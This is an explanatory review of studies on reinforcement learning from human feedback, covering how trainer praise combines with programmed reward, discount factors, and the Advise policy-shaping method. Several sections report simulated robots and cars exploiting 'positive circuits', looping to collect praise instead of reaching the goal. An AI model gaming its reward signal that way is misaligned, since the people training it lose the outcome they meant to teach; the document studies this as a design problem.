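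Action biasing earned the most total reward with both human models, and control sharing came second. Reward shaping and Q augmentation also beat Sarsa(λ) under the better of two settings. With the average human model, several combinations beat both baselines on total reward and on performance in the last 100 episodes. With the best model, only action biasing and control sharing earned more total reward than the TAMER agent alone.

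When Knox and Stone gave Sarsa(λ) 1,000 episodes, almost all of the combinations that had beaten it after 500 were still ahead. This suggests the trainer's guidance led the learner to policies it would have taken much longer to find on its own, or might never have found.

The two settings differed in the learner's initial action values. Sarsa(λ) alone did best when they were 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. Each action the agent tries then looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it explores widely. This undermines a trainer's guidance, because the actions she recommends are the first to lose value. The combinations nearly always did better with initial values of about −120, which is lower than a good policy's return. With these values, the recommended actions gained value when they worked.

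The state potential had the least effect of the eight methods. One explanation comes from *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003), which proved that a Q-learner with a potential-based bonus makes exactly the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to its action values. That addition is the same for every action in a state, so at first it doesn't favour any of them. Knox and Stone built their potential from only the highest Ĥ prediction in each state, which discarded the trainer's view of which action was better.

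### A second task and a range of weights

In 2010, the researchers tried several weights for each method and reported only the best, but someone with a new task wouldn't know which weight to use. Knox and Stone (2011), in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, therefore retested the four successful methods over a range of weights and added a second task, cart pole. In cart pole, the agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole on it, and gets a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. One of the researchers trained the human model for this task. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, give a fuller account.

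| Method | Mountain Car, at its best weight | Cart pole, at its best weight |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Beat both baselines | Beat both baselines |
| Control sharing | Beat both baselines | Beat both baselines |
| Q augmentation | Beat Sarsa(λ); finished above TAMER alone | Beat both baselines, but by less |
| Reward shaping | Beat Sarsa(λ); finished above TAMER alone | About the same as Sarsa(λ) |

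The ranking was similar for performance at each method's worst weight, the range of weights that helped, and whether the same weights worked in both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing were the least sensitive to the choice of weight, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

Action biasing still helped with weights of around 100 in Mountain Car and 200 in cart pole. These weights are less extreme than they look, because Ĥ usually stayed between −2 and 2 while action values in Mountain Car could be near −120. At a weight of 100, a difference of 0.1 in predicted feedback outweighs ten steps of driving. In control sharing, β is a probability, so an agent with β at 1 or above always follows the human model until β fades below 1.

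Knox and Stone concluded that a method did better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it interfered with updates to the action values. Q augmentation does both, and its performance fell in between. The pattern is consistent, but it comes from two small control tasks, one learning algorithm and three models of human reward.

### Training while the agent practises

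A person may not notice that an agent needs help until it has already started learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (2011), Knox, Stone and a colleague describe a version they built that lets the trainer step in at any time. The agent updates Ĥ from the trainer's key presses while it updates Q from the programmed reward.

Two of the researchers acted as trainers. They trained the agent for 10 episodes, starting after 0, 20 or 60 episodes, and the agent then continued alone until episode 500. There were ten sessions for each combination of trainer, starting time and method, or 120 in total.

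Action biasing improved the agent quickly and did better than Sarsa(λ) alone at all three training start times, although easier starting positions may explain part of its lead when training began at episode 60. Reward shaping also helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the trainer leaving and took about 100 episodes to recover. Agents averaged 98 to 104 steps per episode with action biasing and 131 to 162 with reward shaping, depending on when training began and how good the human model was.

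Knox and colleagues attribute the collapse to the same process as in the junction example. The learner kept passing predicted praise back from one state to another, and after enough updates the accumulated praise distorted its policy.

Some of the human models were badly flawed. A TAMER agent that followed one of them alone would have driven back and forth forever from certain starting positions. Agents with action biasing did about as well with the flawed models as with the sound ones, so the programmed reward seems to have corrected the trainers' mistakes.

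### Deciding when the human model should count less

Knox and Stone made the weight on the model of the trainer's feedback depend on how recently she had trained the agent in similar situations. A weight that fades from the first episode doesn't work when she may start training at episode 60, and the agent shouldn't rely on the model in situations she has never judged.

The program describes each situation with a list of features f, each between 0 and 1, which are high when the car is near a particular position and speed. It also keeps a memory value e, up to 1, for each feature. In the 2012 version, the memory of a feature grows by 0.2 times the feature's value on each step of training, and shrinks slightly on every step without training. The weight is

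β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …),

where c is the largest weight allowed.

Suppose there are two features, one for the left hill and one for the right, and c is 100. The trainer has recently concentrated on the left hill, so the memory values are 1 and 0.1. When the car is on the left hill, with features 0.9 and 0.1, the weight is 100 × (0.9 + 0.01) = 91. When it is on the right hill, with features 0.1 and 0.9, the weight is 100 × (0.1 + 0.09) = 19. In the 2011 version, the weight fell to roughly a tenth of its value over 100 episodes without feedback.

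The weight given to the model of the trainer's feedback increases gradually, so a trainer who joins late first sees what the agent has learned by itself and can praise the good parts before that model takes over. Control sharing is less comfortable for the trainer because the agent may switch abruptly between two policies, leaving her unsure which behaviour she is judging.

Knox and Stone tested this version on both tasks with action biasing and control sharing. Both methods did better than Sarsa(λ) whether training began at the start or after 20 to 25 episodes. Even the combination with the smallest lead earned almost twice as much reward as Sarsa(λ). However, each condition had only three runs, all trained by one of the researchers, so the results are best treated as a demonstration.

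Others have set the weight differently. According to Knox and Stone, Sridharan used action biasing in keepaway in 2011 and raised the weight when the human model and the learned values agreed. This protects the agent from a bad trainer, but it also gives a good trainer less influence where the agent's learned values are wrong. Behboudian and colleagues reduce the influence of advice on a fixed schedule. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises such schedules for wasting practice on bad advice and sometimes dropping good advice too soon. It proposes setting the weight with a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option gives the most reward.

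### What the trainer's model represents

These results fit TAMER's assumption that a trainer already considers an action's future consequences when she judges it. If so, her feedback is closer to an action value than to a reward, and summing it over later actions counts the same consequences repeatedly.

Knox and colleagues explain this using discount factors. Under reward shaping, the learned action value is the sum of future programmed reward and future predicted praise. If the discount factor for praise is 0, the praise term reduces to Ĥ(s, a), and the agent chooses exactly as it does under action biasing. In the junction example, the weighted praise for the long route is 18 with a discount factor of 1 and 3 with a discount factor of 0.

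But Ĥ can't be a very accurate action value, because using it as the starting values for Q helped only a little in 2010. Knox and Stone suspected that their settings no longer suited the model after this change. The signal's arbitrary scale may also have mattered, since the trainers weren't told to base the size of their feedback on the number of steps an action saved. The failure of the state potential likewise suggests that Ĥ is most useful for ranking the actions within a state. The trainers may have learned to give that kind of feedback, though, because TAMER uses no other kind. Advise, a later method that treats feedback as evidence about which action is correct, also influences only the agent's choices.

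The comparison between reward shaping and action biasing doesn't show which part of reward shaping caused the collapse. Reward shaping adds up praise over time and also mixes it into the values the agent learns from the task, so either could have been the cause. Behboudian and colleagues separated the two with a learner that adds up advice over time but stores the total separately and uses it only to choose actions. It learned faster with good advice and still found the best policy with misleading advice. This suggests that keeping advice separate from the task values matters, but the advice came from code rather than a person, so the result doesn't settle how human praise should count. Knox and colleagues also thought that a small discount factor above 0 might help an agent that learns from human reward alone.

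## Do trainers praise too much, and should the learner look only one step ahead?

Knox and Stone then tested whether a discount factor above TAMER's 0 would work better with human reward. The answer depended on trainers' tendency to give more praise than criticism.

Two claims are easy to confuse: that people press the approval key more often than the disapproval key, and that a myopic learning algorithm often does better with people's signals than a far-sighted one. The second claim doesn't mean that trainers are short-sighted. The case for TAMER assumes that they look ahead when they judge an action.

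### How much people praise

In Sophie's Kitchen, 69.8% of the players' signals were positive. Sophie generally performed worst in the first quarter of training, but even then 16 of the 18 players gave more praise than criticism. In interviews, several told Thomaz and colleagues that they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback.

Knox and Stone found the same tendency in the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 of them in Tetris and 19 in Mountain Car. Over a whole session, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts.

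Trainers can give more praise than criticism without praising too much, if the agent mostly acts well. The Mountain Car agents learned quickly, so their trainers soon had plenty to approve of. Eight of the Tetris trainers provide better evidence of excessive praise, because their agents couldn't clear even ten lines per game, and many averaged less than one. All eight still gave more praise than criticism. But even a terrible Tetris player makes some reasonable moves, and these counts don't compare the trainers' feedback with the quality of each move. They show that people lean towards praise, but not how much of it was undeserved.

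A TAMER agent can tolerate a lot of extra praise because it only compares actions within the same state. If every signal were 0.5 too high, the best action in each state would still have the highest predicted reward once the agent had tried every action there. A far-sighted agent adds up signals over time, so the extra praise accumulates.

### Discount factors in earlier systems

Knox and Stone (2012) collected the discount factors of earlier systems for *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, partly by emailing the researchers. Researchers rarely set the discount factor below 0.9 with programmed rewards, but they had mostly chosen lower values with human reward, and nobody seemed to have noticed the pattern. The list includes the systems described earlier and a robot that León and others taught in 2011 through imitation and live feedback.

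| System | Kind of task | Discount factor | Present value of a reward of 1 ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Either | 0 | 0 |
| Cobot | Continuing | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Sophie's Kitchen | Episodic | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Suay and Chernova's sorting robot | Continuing | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Tenorio-Gonzalez and others' voice-trained robot | Episodic | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| León and others' robot | Continuing | 0.9 | 0.35 |
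| Pilarski and colleagues' artificial arm | Continuing | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The artificial arm's learner was also short-sighted in real time, despite its discount factor of 0.99, because it took a step every 5 milliseconds. One second is 200 steps, and 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13, so a reward one second away counted for about an eighth as much as an immediate one. In the grid of 30 squares, where each move takes 0.8 seconds, the same discounting per second would require a discount factor of about 0.2. Measured in seconds, the arm's learner was far more short-sighted than Cobot, whose actions were minutes apart.

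Knox and Stone suspected that the low values had something to do with praise.

### How praise can keep a robot from its goal

Suppose a trainer presses the approval key once whenever the robot in the grid moves closer to the goal, and does nothing when it moves away. A robot that keeps stepping forward and back earns an average of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, doing this forever is worth about

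0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50.

In an episodic task, entering the goal ends the run, so the praise stops too. A robot one move from the goal can therefore collect a reward of 1 by going in, or about 50 by turning back to earn more praise. Knox and Stone use the term *positive circuit* for a loop that earns net praise each time around.

The trainer could try to make the goal more rewarding than the loop by pressing the key more times when the robot enters the goal. In this example, one press is enough if the discount factor is 0.5. She needs two presses at 0.7, five at 0.9 and fifty at 0.99. At 1, the loop's total reward is infinite, so no number of presses is enough.

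The simulated cyclist that rode in circles had the same problem, but its bonus came from a programmer, who could rewrite it. A trainer would have to make sure that no loop in the task earned net praise, which Knox and Stone thought might be a very unnatural way to give feedback. One such loop is enough to cause trouble, and even a trainer who criticises more than she praises can create one by accident.

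### Nineteen recorded trainers

For their first test, Knox and Stone reused models of human reward learned from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents in Mountain Car. They used each model's predictions as the reward for a version of Sarsa(λ) that could search up to three steps ahead. They ran it for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors, ending an episode if the car had not reached the top within 400 steps.

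The learner ended up with the worst possible performance under all 19 models when the discount factor was 1, and under 18 of them when it was 0.99. The researchers watched five of the cars with a discount factor of 1, and each was repeating roughly the same loop. Many of the learners drove well at first, then quickly got worse.

The learners were seeking human reward, as they were designed to. Under every model, the car collected more predicted human reward per episode with a discount factor of 1 than with 0. As the discount factor rose, the car generally collected more of this reward but drove worse.

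However, the 19 people had trained agents that maximized only immediate reward, and they had probably adapted their feedback to those agents. People training a car that also maximized future reward might have used the keys differently.

### Training a far-sighted robot

To find out, Knox and Stone needed a far-sighted agent that responded quickly enough for a person to train it live. They built VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER's model of human reward, Ĥ, with *value iteration*, a standard planning method. The agent knows where each move leads, so it can work out how much predicted praise it could collect from every square. It repeatedly applies the update

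V(s) ← max [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where V(s) is the value of square s, s′ is the next square and the maximum runs over the available actions. VI-TAMER updates all 30 squares about 40 times during each 0.8-second move. Within a few moves of a key press, the robot therefore acts almost perfectly according to its current model of the trainer. If it still fails, the fault probably lies in what the designers told it to maximise.

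Knox and Stone recruited people online and randomly assigned them to robots with different discount factors. After excluding a few for reasons such as incomplete records or too little feedback, they had data from 42 trainers. They told trainers to teach the robot to find water as fast as possible and let them decide when to give reward. Each session ended after the robot reached the goal five times or made 300 moves.

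Performance fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Robots with a discount factor of 0 were significantly more likely to reach the goal five times than robots at 0.9 or 1. The difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been due to chance.

In every group, the robots that never reached the goal had the trainers who gave the most praise relative to criticism. The amount of praise a robot could receive and still reach the goal also shrank as the discount factor rose. Positive circuits would produce both patterns, which would be very odd if praise simply meant that the robot was doing well.

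The researchers then searched the 42 finished reward models for loops and found that 35 models had at least one positive circuit. With a discount factor of 1, all 35 would have made an optimal robot avoid the goal. Half of the trainers who gave mostly criticism still created a positive circuit.

### The trainers changed too

All ten people who trained a robot with a discount factor of 0 gave more praise than criticism. At 0.7, five of the eight did. But at 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more criticism. One person training at 0.9 explained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

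The positive bias therefore depends on the learner. The 45 people who had favoured praise in the earlier TAMER studies were all training agents with a discount factor of 0, which respond visibly to praise. The far-sighted robots behaved worse, so their trainers had more to criticise. Criticism was also more useful to these trainers, because it could stop a loop from yielding net positive reward. The experiment doesn't separate these two reasons, and the two groups with the highest discount factors had only seven people each. But Knox and Stone assigned trainers at random, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain the shift.

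The same dependence showed up in Sophie's Kitchen, where players' positive and negative signals evened out once they had a separate way to encourage Sophie. The bias toward praise looks like a fixed human habit, but it may partly be a response to interfaces that give people no other way to encourage the learner.

### Making the goal a way back to the start

A positive circuit keeps the robot away from the goal because reaching the goal cuts off further praise. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by making the task continue past the goal, so that the robot's expected reward for reaching it included praise from the next run.

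In the earlier example, a robot that follows the correct route earns praise for nearly every move, run after run. At a discount factor of 0.99, that praise is worth close to 100. Stepping back and forth is still worth only about 50, so the robot goes to the goal.

There is also a more general reason to expect this to work. If a trainer's signals are all 0.5 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, the surplus adds 50 to the value of every policy in a continuing task, so it can't change which one is best. In an episodic task, it adds only about 9 to the value of a policy that reaches the goal in 19 moves, but 50 to that of one that wanders forever.

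Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with the continuing task and data from 107 new trainers. Robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did about equally well, and those at 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Robots with a discount factor of 1 did worse, but this isn't a sensible setting for a continuing task, since the total reward can be infinite. Based on this result, Knox and Stone describe VI-TAMER as the first successful far-sighted learner. They don't count the artificial arm, because its steps were very short.

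More praise had gone with worse performance, but at discount factors of 0.9 and below, the robots that did best were now the ones whose trainers gave relatively more praise.

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, write that Knox and Stone reduced the harm from positive bias by making the agent value long-term reward. This is an example of how the claims about praise and discounting get mixed up. Valuing long-term reward had made the bias harmful, and making the task continuing reduced that harm.

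### What the far-sighted robots had learned

Even if all discount factors below 1 work about equally well, Knox and Stone saw a possible reason to use a far-sighted learner, which is that it might learn the goal of the task as well as which moves to make. A trainer has to teach a myopic robot move by move, but she can also convey the goal to a far-sighted one, for example by rewarding only the move that reaches the water.

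They tested this with the robots that had reached the goal five times within 300 moves. First, they started each robot from ten squares that were not on the shortest route. Of these robots, 19 had a discount factor of 0.99, and 18 of those found the goal from all ten squares within 100 moves. Robots with lower discount factors did so less often.

This result doesn't necessarily mean that the robots had learned the goal. A far-sighted robot that has a map can plan a few moves back to a route where it used to receive praise, and that route leads to the goal. The robots may also have visited these squares more often during training at some discount factors than at others, as Knox and Stone point out.

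In a harder second test, they placed an obstacle two squares below the goal, which blocked the route the robots had learned, and checked whether the robots could still reach the goal within 100 moves.

| Discount factor | Robots that found another way |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

This is better evidence that trainers had communicated something about the goal, since returning to the old route would lead to the obstacle. Even so, about half of the robots at 0.99 failed. Many people seem to have trained mainly by approving of moves they would have made themselves, which conveys little about why those moves were good.

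The possible benefit is large, because an agent that has learned the goal might find a better route than its trainer had in mind, which a myopic agent can do only by accident.

### When the robot plans only around itself

VI-TAMER can update every square because there are only 30. In a task with millions of states, an agent has to focus on the ones it is likely to reach soon. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) therefore introduced a second version, aVI-TAMER, which simulates sequences of 40 moves from its current square and updates only the squares along them. It chooses these sequences with a search method that had worked well in the board game Go.

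They compared the two versions on the continuing task, both with a discount factor of 0.99. VI-TAMER first reached the goal after 93 moves on average, while aVI-TAMER took 272 and was much less likely to reach the goal ten times before training ended.

The researchers blame praise again. All the values start at 0, and most feedback is positive, so each update tends to raise the value of a square near the robot. If the predicted reward around it averages 0.5 per move, those values rise towards 50. Squares the planner has never updated, including those near the goal, stay at 0. The robot therefore turns back towards familiar squares, where it updates the same values again. The trainer also can't praise it for moves near the goal if it never gets there.

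Maps of the learned values support this explanation, because many distant squares still had their original value of 0. The earlier argument that surplus praise is harmless in a continuing task holds only when the agent has worked out the values properly everywhere. aVI-TAMER also performed far fewer updates per move, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the result. Each extra move of look-ahead roughly quadruples the number of possible sequences, so a planner four times faster could search less than one move deeper with the same thoroughness.

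With this kind of local planning, making the task continuing rather than episodic didn't clearly improve overall performance, but it may have made good behaviour last longer. Of the robots that completed a perfect run early on, 4 of 11 later got worse in the continuing version, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version. This difference approached statistical significance but didn't reach it.

When Knox and Stone reran the 19 recorded trainer models in Mountain Car with a continuing task, performance improved at every discount factor of 0.3 or more. The best average came at 0.7, but it was only about eight steps per episode better than at 0, and the difference wasn't significant. Performance still fell badly above 0.9. Ordinary Q-learning and Sarsa also concentrate their updates around the states they visit, so the success in the small grid doesn't show that these algorithms would cope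 with a high discount factor.

### A pit near the start

In the earlier experiments, a run in the grid could end only in success. For their last experiment, Knox and Stone added a black pit closer to the start than the goal was. They tested VI-TAMER and aVI-TAMER on both the episodic and the continuing task, using a discount factor of 0.99 and data from 59 trainers.

VI-TAMER on the continuing task did best, with a far higher success rate than on the episodic task. This is stronger evidence than the earlier comparison between groups of 42 and 107, because the researchers randomly assigned trainers to the two versions within one experiment. The experiment did not support their prediction that the pit would widen the gap between continuing and episodic tasks for aVI-TAMER.

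On the episodic task, the robot using aVI-TAMER did better than the one using VI-TAMER, even though it planned less well. Weaker planning can help when an agent has the wrong objective. Here, VI-TAMER was probably better at finding positive circuits, while aVI-TAMER sometimes missed them and reached the goal instead.

### Other ways to deal with surplus praise

The simplest remedy would be to make all human reward negative. If every move is punished, the robot will learn to finish as soon as possible. Knox and Stone rejected this because the quickest way to finish may be to fail. In the grid with the pit, constant punishment would teach the robot to jump in. The designer would have to know in advance that every possible ending was good, which would take that decision away from the trainer.

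*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) discusses leaving out praise altogether to avoid positive circuits, but warns that the agent may then have too little information to learn complex tasks. Trainers tend to use praise and criticism for different purposes, so one can't simply replace the other.

An agent could also give the end of a run a positive value, much as finishing one job frees a person to do something else. The continuing task already does this, because the goal takes on the value of starting again. Knox and Stone didn't test other values.

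For local planners, a designer could set the initial values high so that unfamiliar squares look attractive. Knox and Stone argued against this in 2013 because the robot would explore everywhere, ignore much of its feedback and exhaust the trainer. In a later article they were more open to mild optimism, such as starting every reward prediction at an estimate of the trainer's average reward. That would at least stop a square from looking bad just because the robot had never been there, but they left this idea for future work.

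Another approach is to measure the bias and correct for it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests comparing a person's ratings with a reference set of behaviour whose quality is known. This could work if a trainer's bias stayed the same, but the grid experiment suggests that a correction measured with one learner may be wrong for another.

Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, tried a cruder correction. Their program checks the trainer's praise against a programmed reward. If she praises too many poor actions, the program starts turning some of her praise into criticism at random. In a small grid game where two thirds of the feedback was positive, this method scored higher than ordinary TAMER, though its score was still negative after ten episodes. But the method needs a programmed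 reward, and a designer who has one could let the agent learn from it directly, as in TAMER+RL.

Eggers and colleagues present their method as a way out of positive circuits, but ordinary TAMER doesn't add up future praise, so the total praise available from a loop doesn't affect its choices. It can still go round in circles if the trainer has praised the wrong move in several squares, but this results from the mistaken labels rather than from looking ahead.

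Knox and Stone advised using a myopic learner for practical applications and developing far-sighted learners for continuing tasks as a research project. This seems reasonable on their evidence, at least for tasks with a goal. They also warned that changing the interface, instructions or task could affect the results.

### Later evidence

More recent work has also found the positive bias, though the evidence is thin. In a pilot study, Eggers and colleagues showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. Half of the recordings showed clear failures. People pressed one key to praise the robot and another to criticize it as they watched, and on average they gave 1.71 times as much praise as criticism. The ratio was 2.65 when the robot had a cuter face, with larger eyes set lower down, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

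Since these were recordings, the participants couldn't have been trying to help the robot learn during the session, although some still said encouraging things to it. This suggests the bias doesn't come entirely from people adapting to a learner. However, averaging each person's ratio of praise to criticism makes praise look more common than it is. If one person praises twice as often as she criticises and another does the reverse, their ratios average 1.25, even though their praise and criticism balance overall. The failed attempts may also have included some movements that deserved praise.

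According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), Loftin and others found that some trainers mainly reward correct actions, some mainly punish mistakes, and others give hardly any feedback. Their choice depended partly on their experience with training pets.

Ho and others later found that people's rewards can create positive circuits in other tasks too, which supports the central part of Knox and Stone's explanation. Repeats of the discounting experiments are much harder to find, so the comparison between discount factors still rests mostly on one research group's work with two tasks, a car on a hill and a grid of 30 squares. The myopic approach has remained in use. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) studied whether an agent could learn from the facial expressions of the museum visitors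 who had trained it to play Infinite Mario. They still treated each smile or frown as a judgement of what the agent had just done.

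## Is the trainer scoring an action or saying which action is right?

Knox and Stone showed how a far-sighted robot can go wrong by adding up its trainer's praise. But people may not expect a learner to add up praise. A parent who gives a child a sticker for using the toilet may intend it as a reward, hoping the child will want to earn more, or as a message that using the toilet was the right thing to do.

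### A dog, a path and a garden

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task to find out whether people who give rewards are scoring an action or saying which action is right. A virtual dog moves around a three-by-three grid of tiles. A path runs up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles are a garden. The dog should get from the bottom left corner to the house without entering the garden, so the correct moves are up, up, right, right.

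Thirty-nine people recruited online watched 24 dogs make one move each, which covered every possible move. After each move they set a slider anywhere from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) marked in between.

Suppose a teacher is training a dog to follow a path into a house, praising every correct move and scolding every incorrect one. The dog could walk up, up and right along the path, then go down through the garden and back to the start. It earns 1.5 for the three moves along the path, loses 1 for the two garden moves, and earns 0.5 for stepping back onto the path. Each lap therefore earns 1 in total, making it a positive circuit. A dog that wants as much praise as possible has a reason to keep circling, but a dog that takes praise to mean "correct" will go into the house.

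People who expected the dogs to maximise reward should have avoided creating this loop, but 36 of the 39 gave net reward for it, and a lap earned 1.20 on average. They didn't seem to think the scoldings would deter a dog, since about nine in ten said that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing.

Only one person gave feedback that would suit a learner that maximises reward. Seventeen mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded any move that ended on the path, even if the dog was walking away from the house, so a dog could have earned rewards by pacing back and forth. Most of this group had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they probably hadn't misunderstood it. They may have wanted to teach the dogs to stay on the path before teaching them where it led.

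### Teachers who kept feeding the loop

A teacher who sees each dog make only one move cannot notice a loop, so the researchers had 37 people train a single dog over eight "game days". The dog followed a script in which its behaviour improved until it was perfect on days six and seven, and on the last day it walked the loop. Walking the loop still earned an average reward of 0.67, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive net reward.

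Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, repeated this with 41 people and seven perfect days before the loop. The loop earned only 0.19 on average, not significantly different from zero. People had gradually reduced their rewards for correct moves but hadn't stopped giving them. This weakens the case for communication a little, because someone who uses treats as reinforcement might also wean a dog off them.

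The most demanding test used dogs that actually learned from the feedback. In each of three studies, 180 people trained one of six kinds of learner for ten game days of up to ten moves each. Four of the learners maximised reward, either by Q-learning or by planning ahead. The other two treated each signal as evidence of what the trainer wanted. They started with a list of possible policies (2,592 in one version) and gave more weight to those that fit the feedback.

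People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they had far more success teaching the evidence-based learners to go into the house. The reward maximisers tended to stay outside and collect more praise. They could be taught to go in, since a simulated teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished mistakes succeeded with all six kinds of learner. But people didn't cut their rewards when a learner exploited them. They also had less success with the planners than with the Q-learners, even though planning is the better way to maximise reward. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without dirtying a white carpet.

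This is the strongest evidence that people use rewards as messages, because they kept doing so even when it visibly failed. *Punishment*, by Sarin, Ho and colleagues, similarly found that people expect a punishment that sends a message but imposes no loss to work as well as one that imposes a loss. However, ten short days may not have been long enough for people to work out what was going wrong. The experiments also don't show how real dogs and children interpret rewards.

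The results don't count against TAMER either. Ho and colleagues point out that the two interpretations lead to the same choices when the discount factor is low enough, so a myopic learner could also have learned from these teachers. Some of the far-sighted dogs might also have done better in Knox and Stone's continuing task, where the dog would start again after reaching the house. If a teacher praises only correct moves, going home earns 0.5 per move and walking laps earns about 0.17, so the dog would do best to keep going home. But if a teacher rewards any step on the path, pacing would still earn about as much as going home.

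### From labels to probabilities

If a key press is evidence about the correct action, a learner must account for how reliable that evidence is. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) does this with an algorithm called Advise. Like TAMER+RL, Advise works alongside a learner with a programmed reward, but it never converts the trainer's feedback into a reward or a value.

Advise assumes that the trainer knows the right action but that some of her labels come out wrong. The *consistency* C is the probability that a label is correct. Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action really is right, the probability of those labels is proportional to C^r × (1 − C)^w. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)^r × C^w. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the action is right is

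C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), where Δ = r − w.

With C at 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is right, and one "wrong" label gives 0.2. Two "right" labels give 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. With C at 0.5, the trainer is guessing, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many labels she gives.

Advise uses only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels, so two "right" labels count the same as twelve "right" and ten "wrong". This follows from the assumption that the trainer's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful. A trainer who misunderstands a situation will probably mislabel it every time, and five identical mistakes would lead Advise to assign a probability of 99.9% to the wrong answer.

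Griffith and colleagues also assumed that the trainer has a single right action in mind for each state. Each action then gets a weight of (C / (1 − C))^Δ, and the probability that it is the right one is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If a robot in the grid has four possible moves, one "right" label for moving up gives that move a weight of 4 and leaves the other three at 1, so the probability that up is the right move is 4/7, or about 0.57.

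The learner's own experience provides another set of probabilities. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single number. The program repeatedly draws a value for each action and counts how often each action has the highest value. Advise then multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

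Suppose the robot's experience gives left a probability of 0.5, up 0.3, and the other two moves 0.1 each. The trainer's label raises up's score to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, while left stays at 0.5 and the others at 0.1 each. The robot now chooses up with a probability of 1.2 / 1.9, or 0.63. If further experience raises left to 0.95 and lowers up to 0.03, the robot still chooses left with a probability of 0.87 after the same label. The trainer's influence shrinks as the robot's estimates become more certain, so the designer doesn't need a fading schedule like the one in TAMER+RL.

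### Simulated teachers and real ones

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods from TAMER+RL on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They simulated the human teacher with a program that knew the best action in every state, and varied how often it gave a label and how often the label was correct. In the table, 0 means no improvement over learning without a teacher, and 1 is the largest possible improvement over 300 games.

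| Labels | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| After every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 |
| After 10% of actions, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
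| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| After 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Advise did best in six of the eight cases, and bad labels hardly harmed it. But the comparison favoured Advise, because it received the true value of C each time, while the other methods kept settings the researchers had chosen for a perfect teacher.

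In practice, nobody knows C exactly. When the true value was 0.8 and Advise assumed 0.55, it learned only slightly faster than without a teacher. It learned faster when it assumed 1.0 than when it assumed the correct value, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy, especially if labels are rare.

The simulated teacher also fitted the algorithm's assumptions perfectly. Where a state had several equally good actions, the researchers added a small penalty to all but one so that only one would be right. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested the method on feedback from 26 volunteers, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed "c" for a correct action or "b" for a bad one. The game paused after every move to give them time to judge it.

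A Q-learner then played 1,000 games with the help of each person's labels. The researchers set C to 0.7 and judged each action separately, so several actions in a state could be right. These are the average scores on two boards:

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
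| People told that silence would mean "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would mean "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

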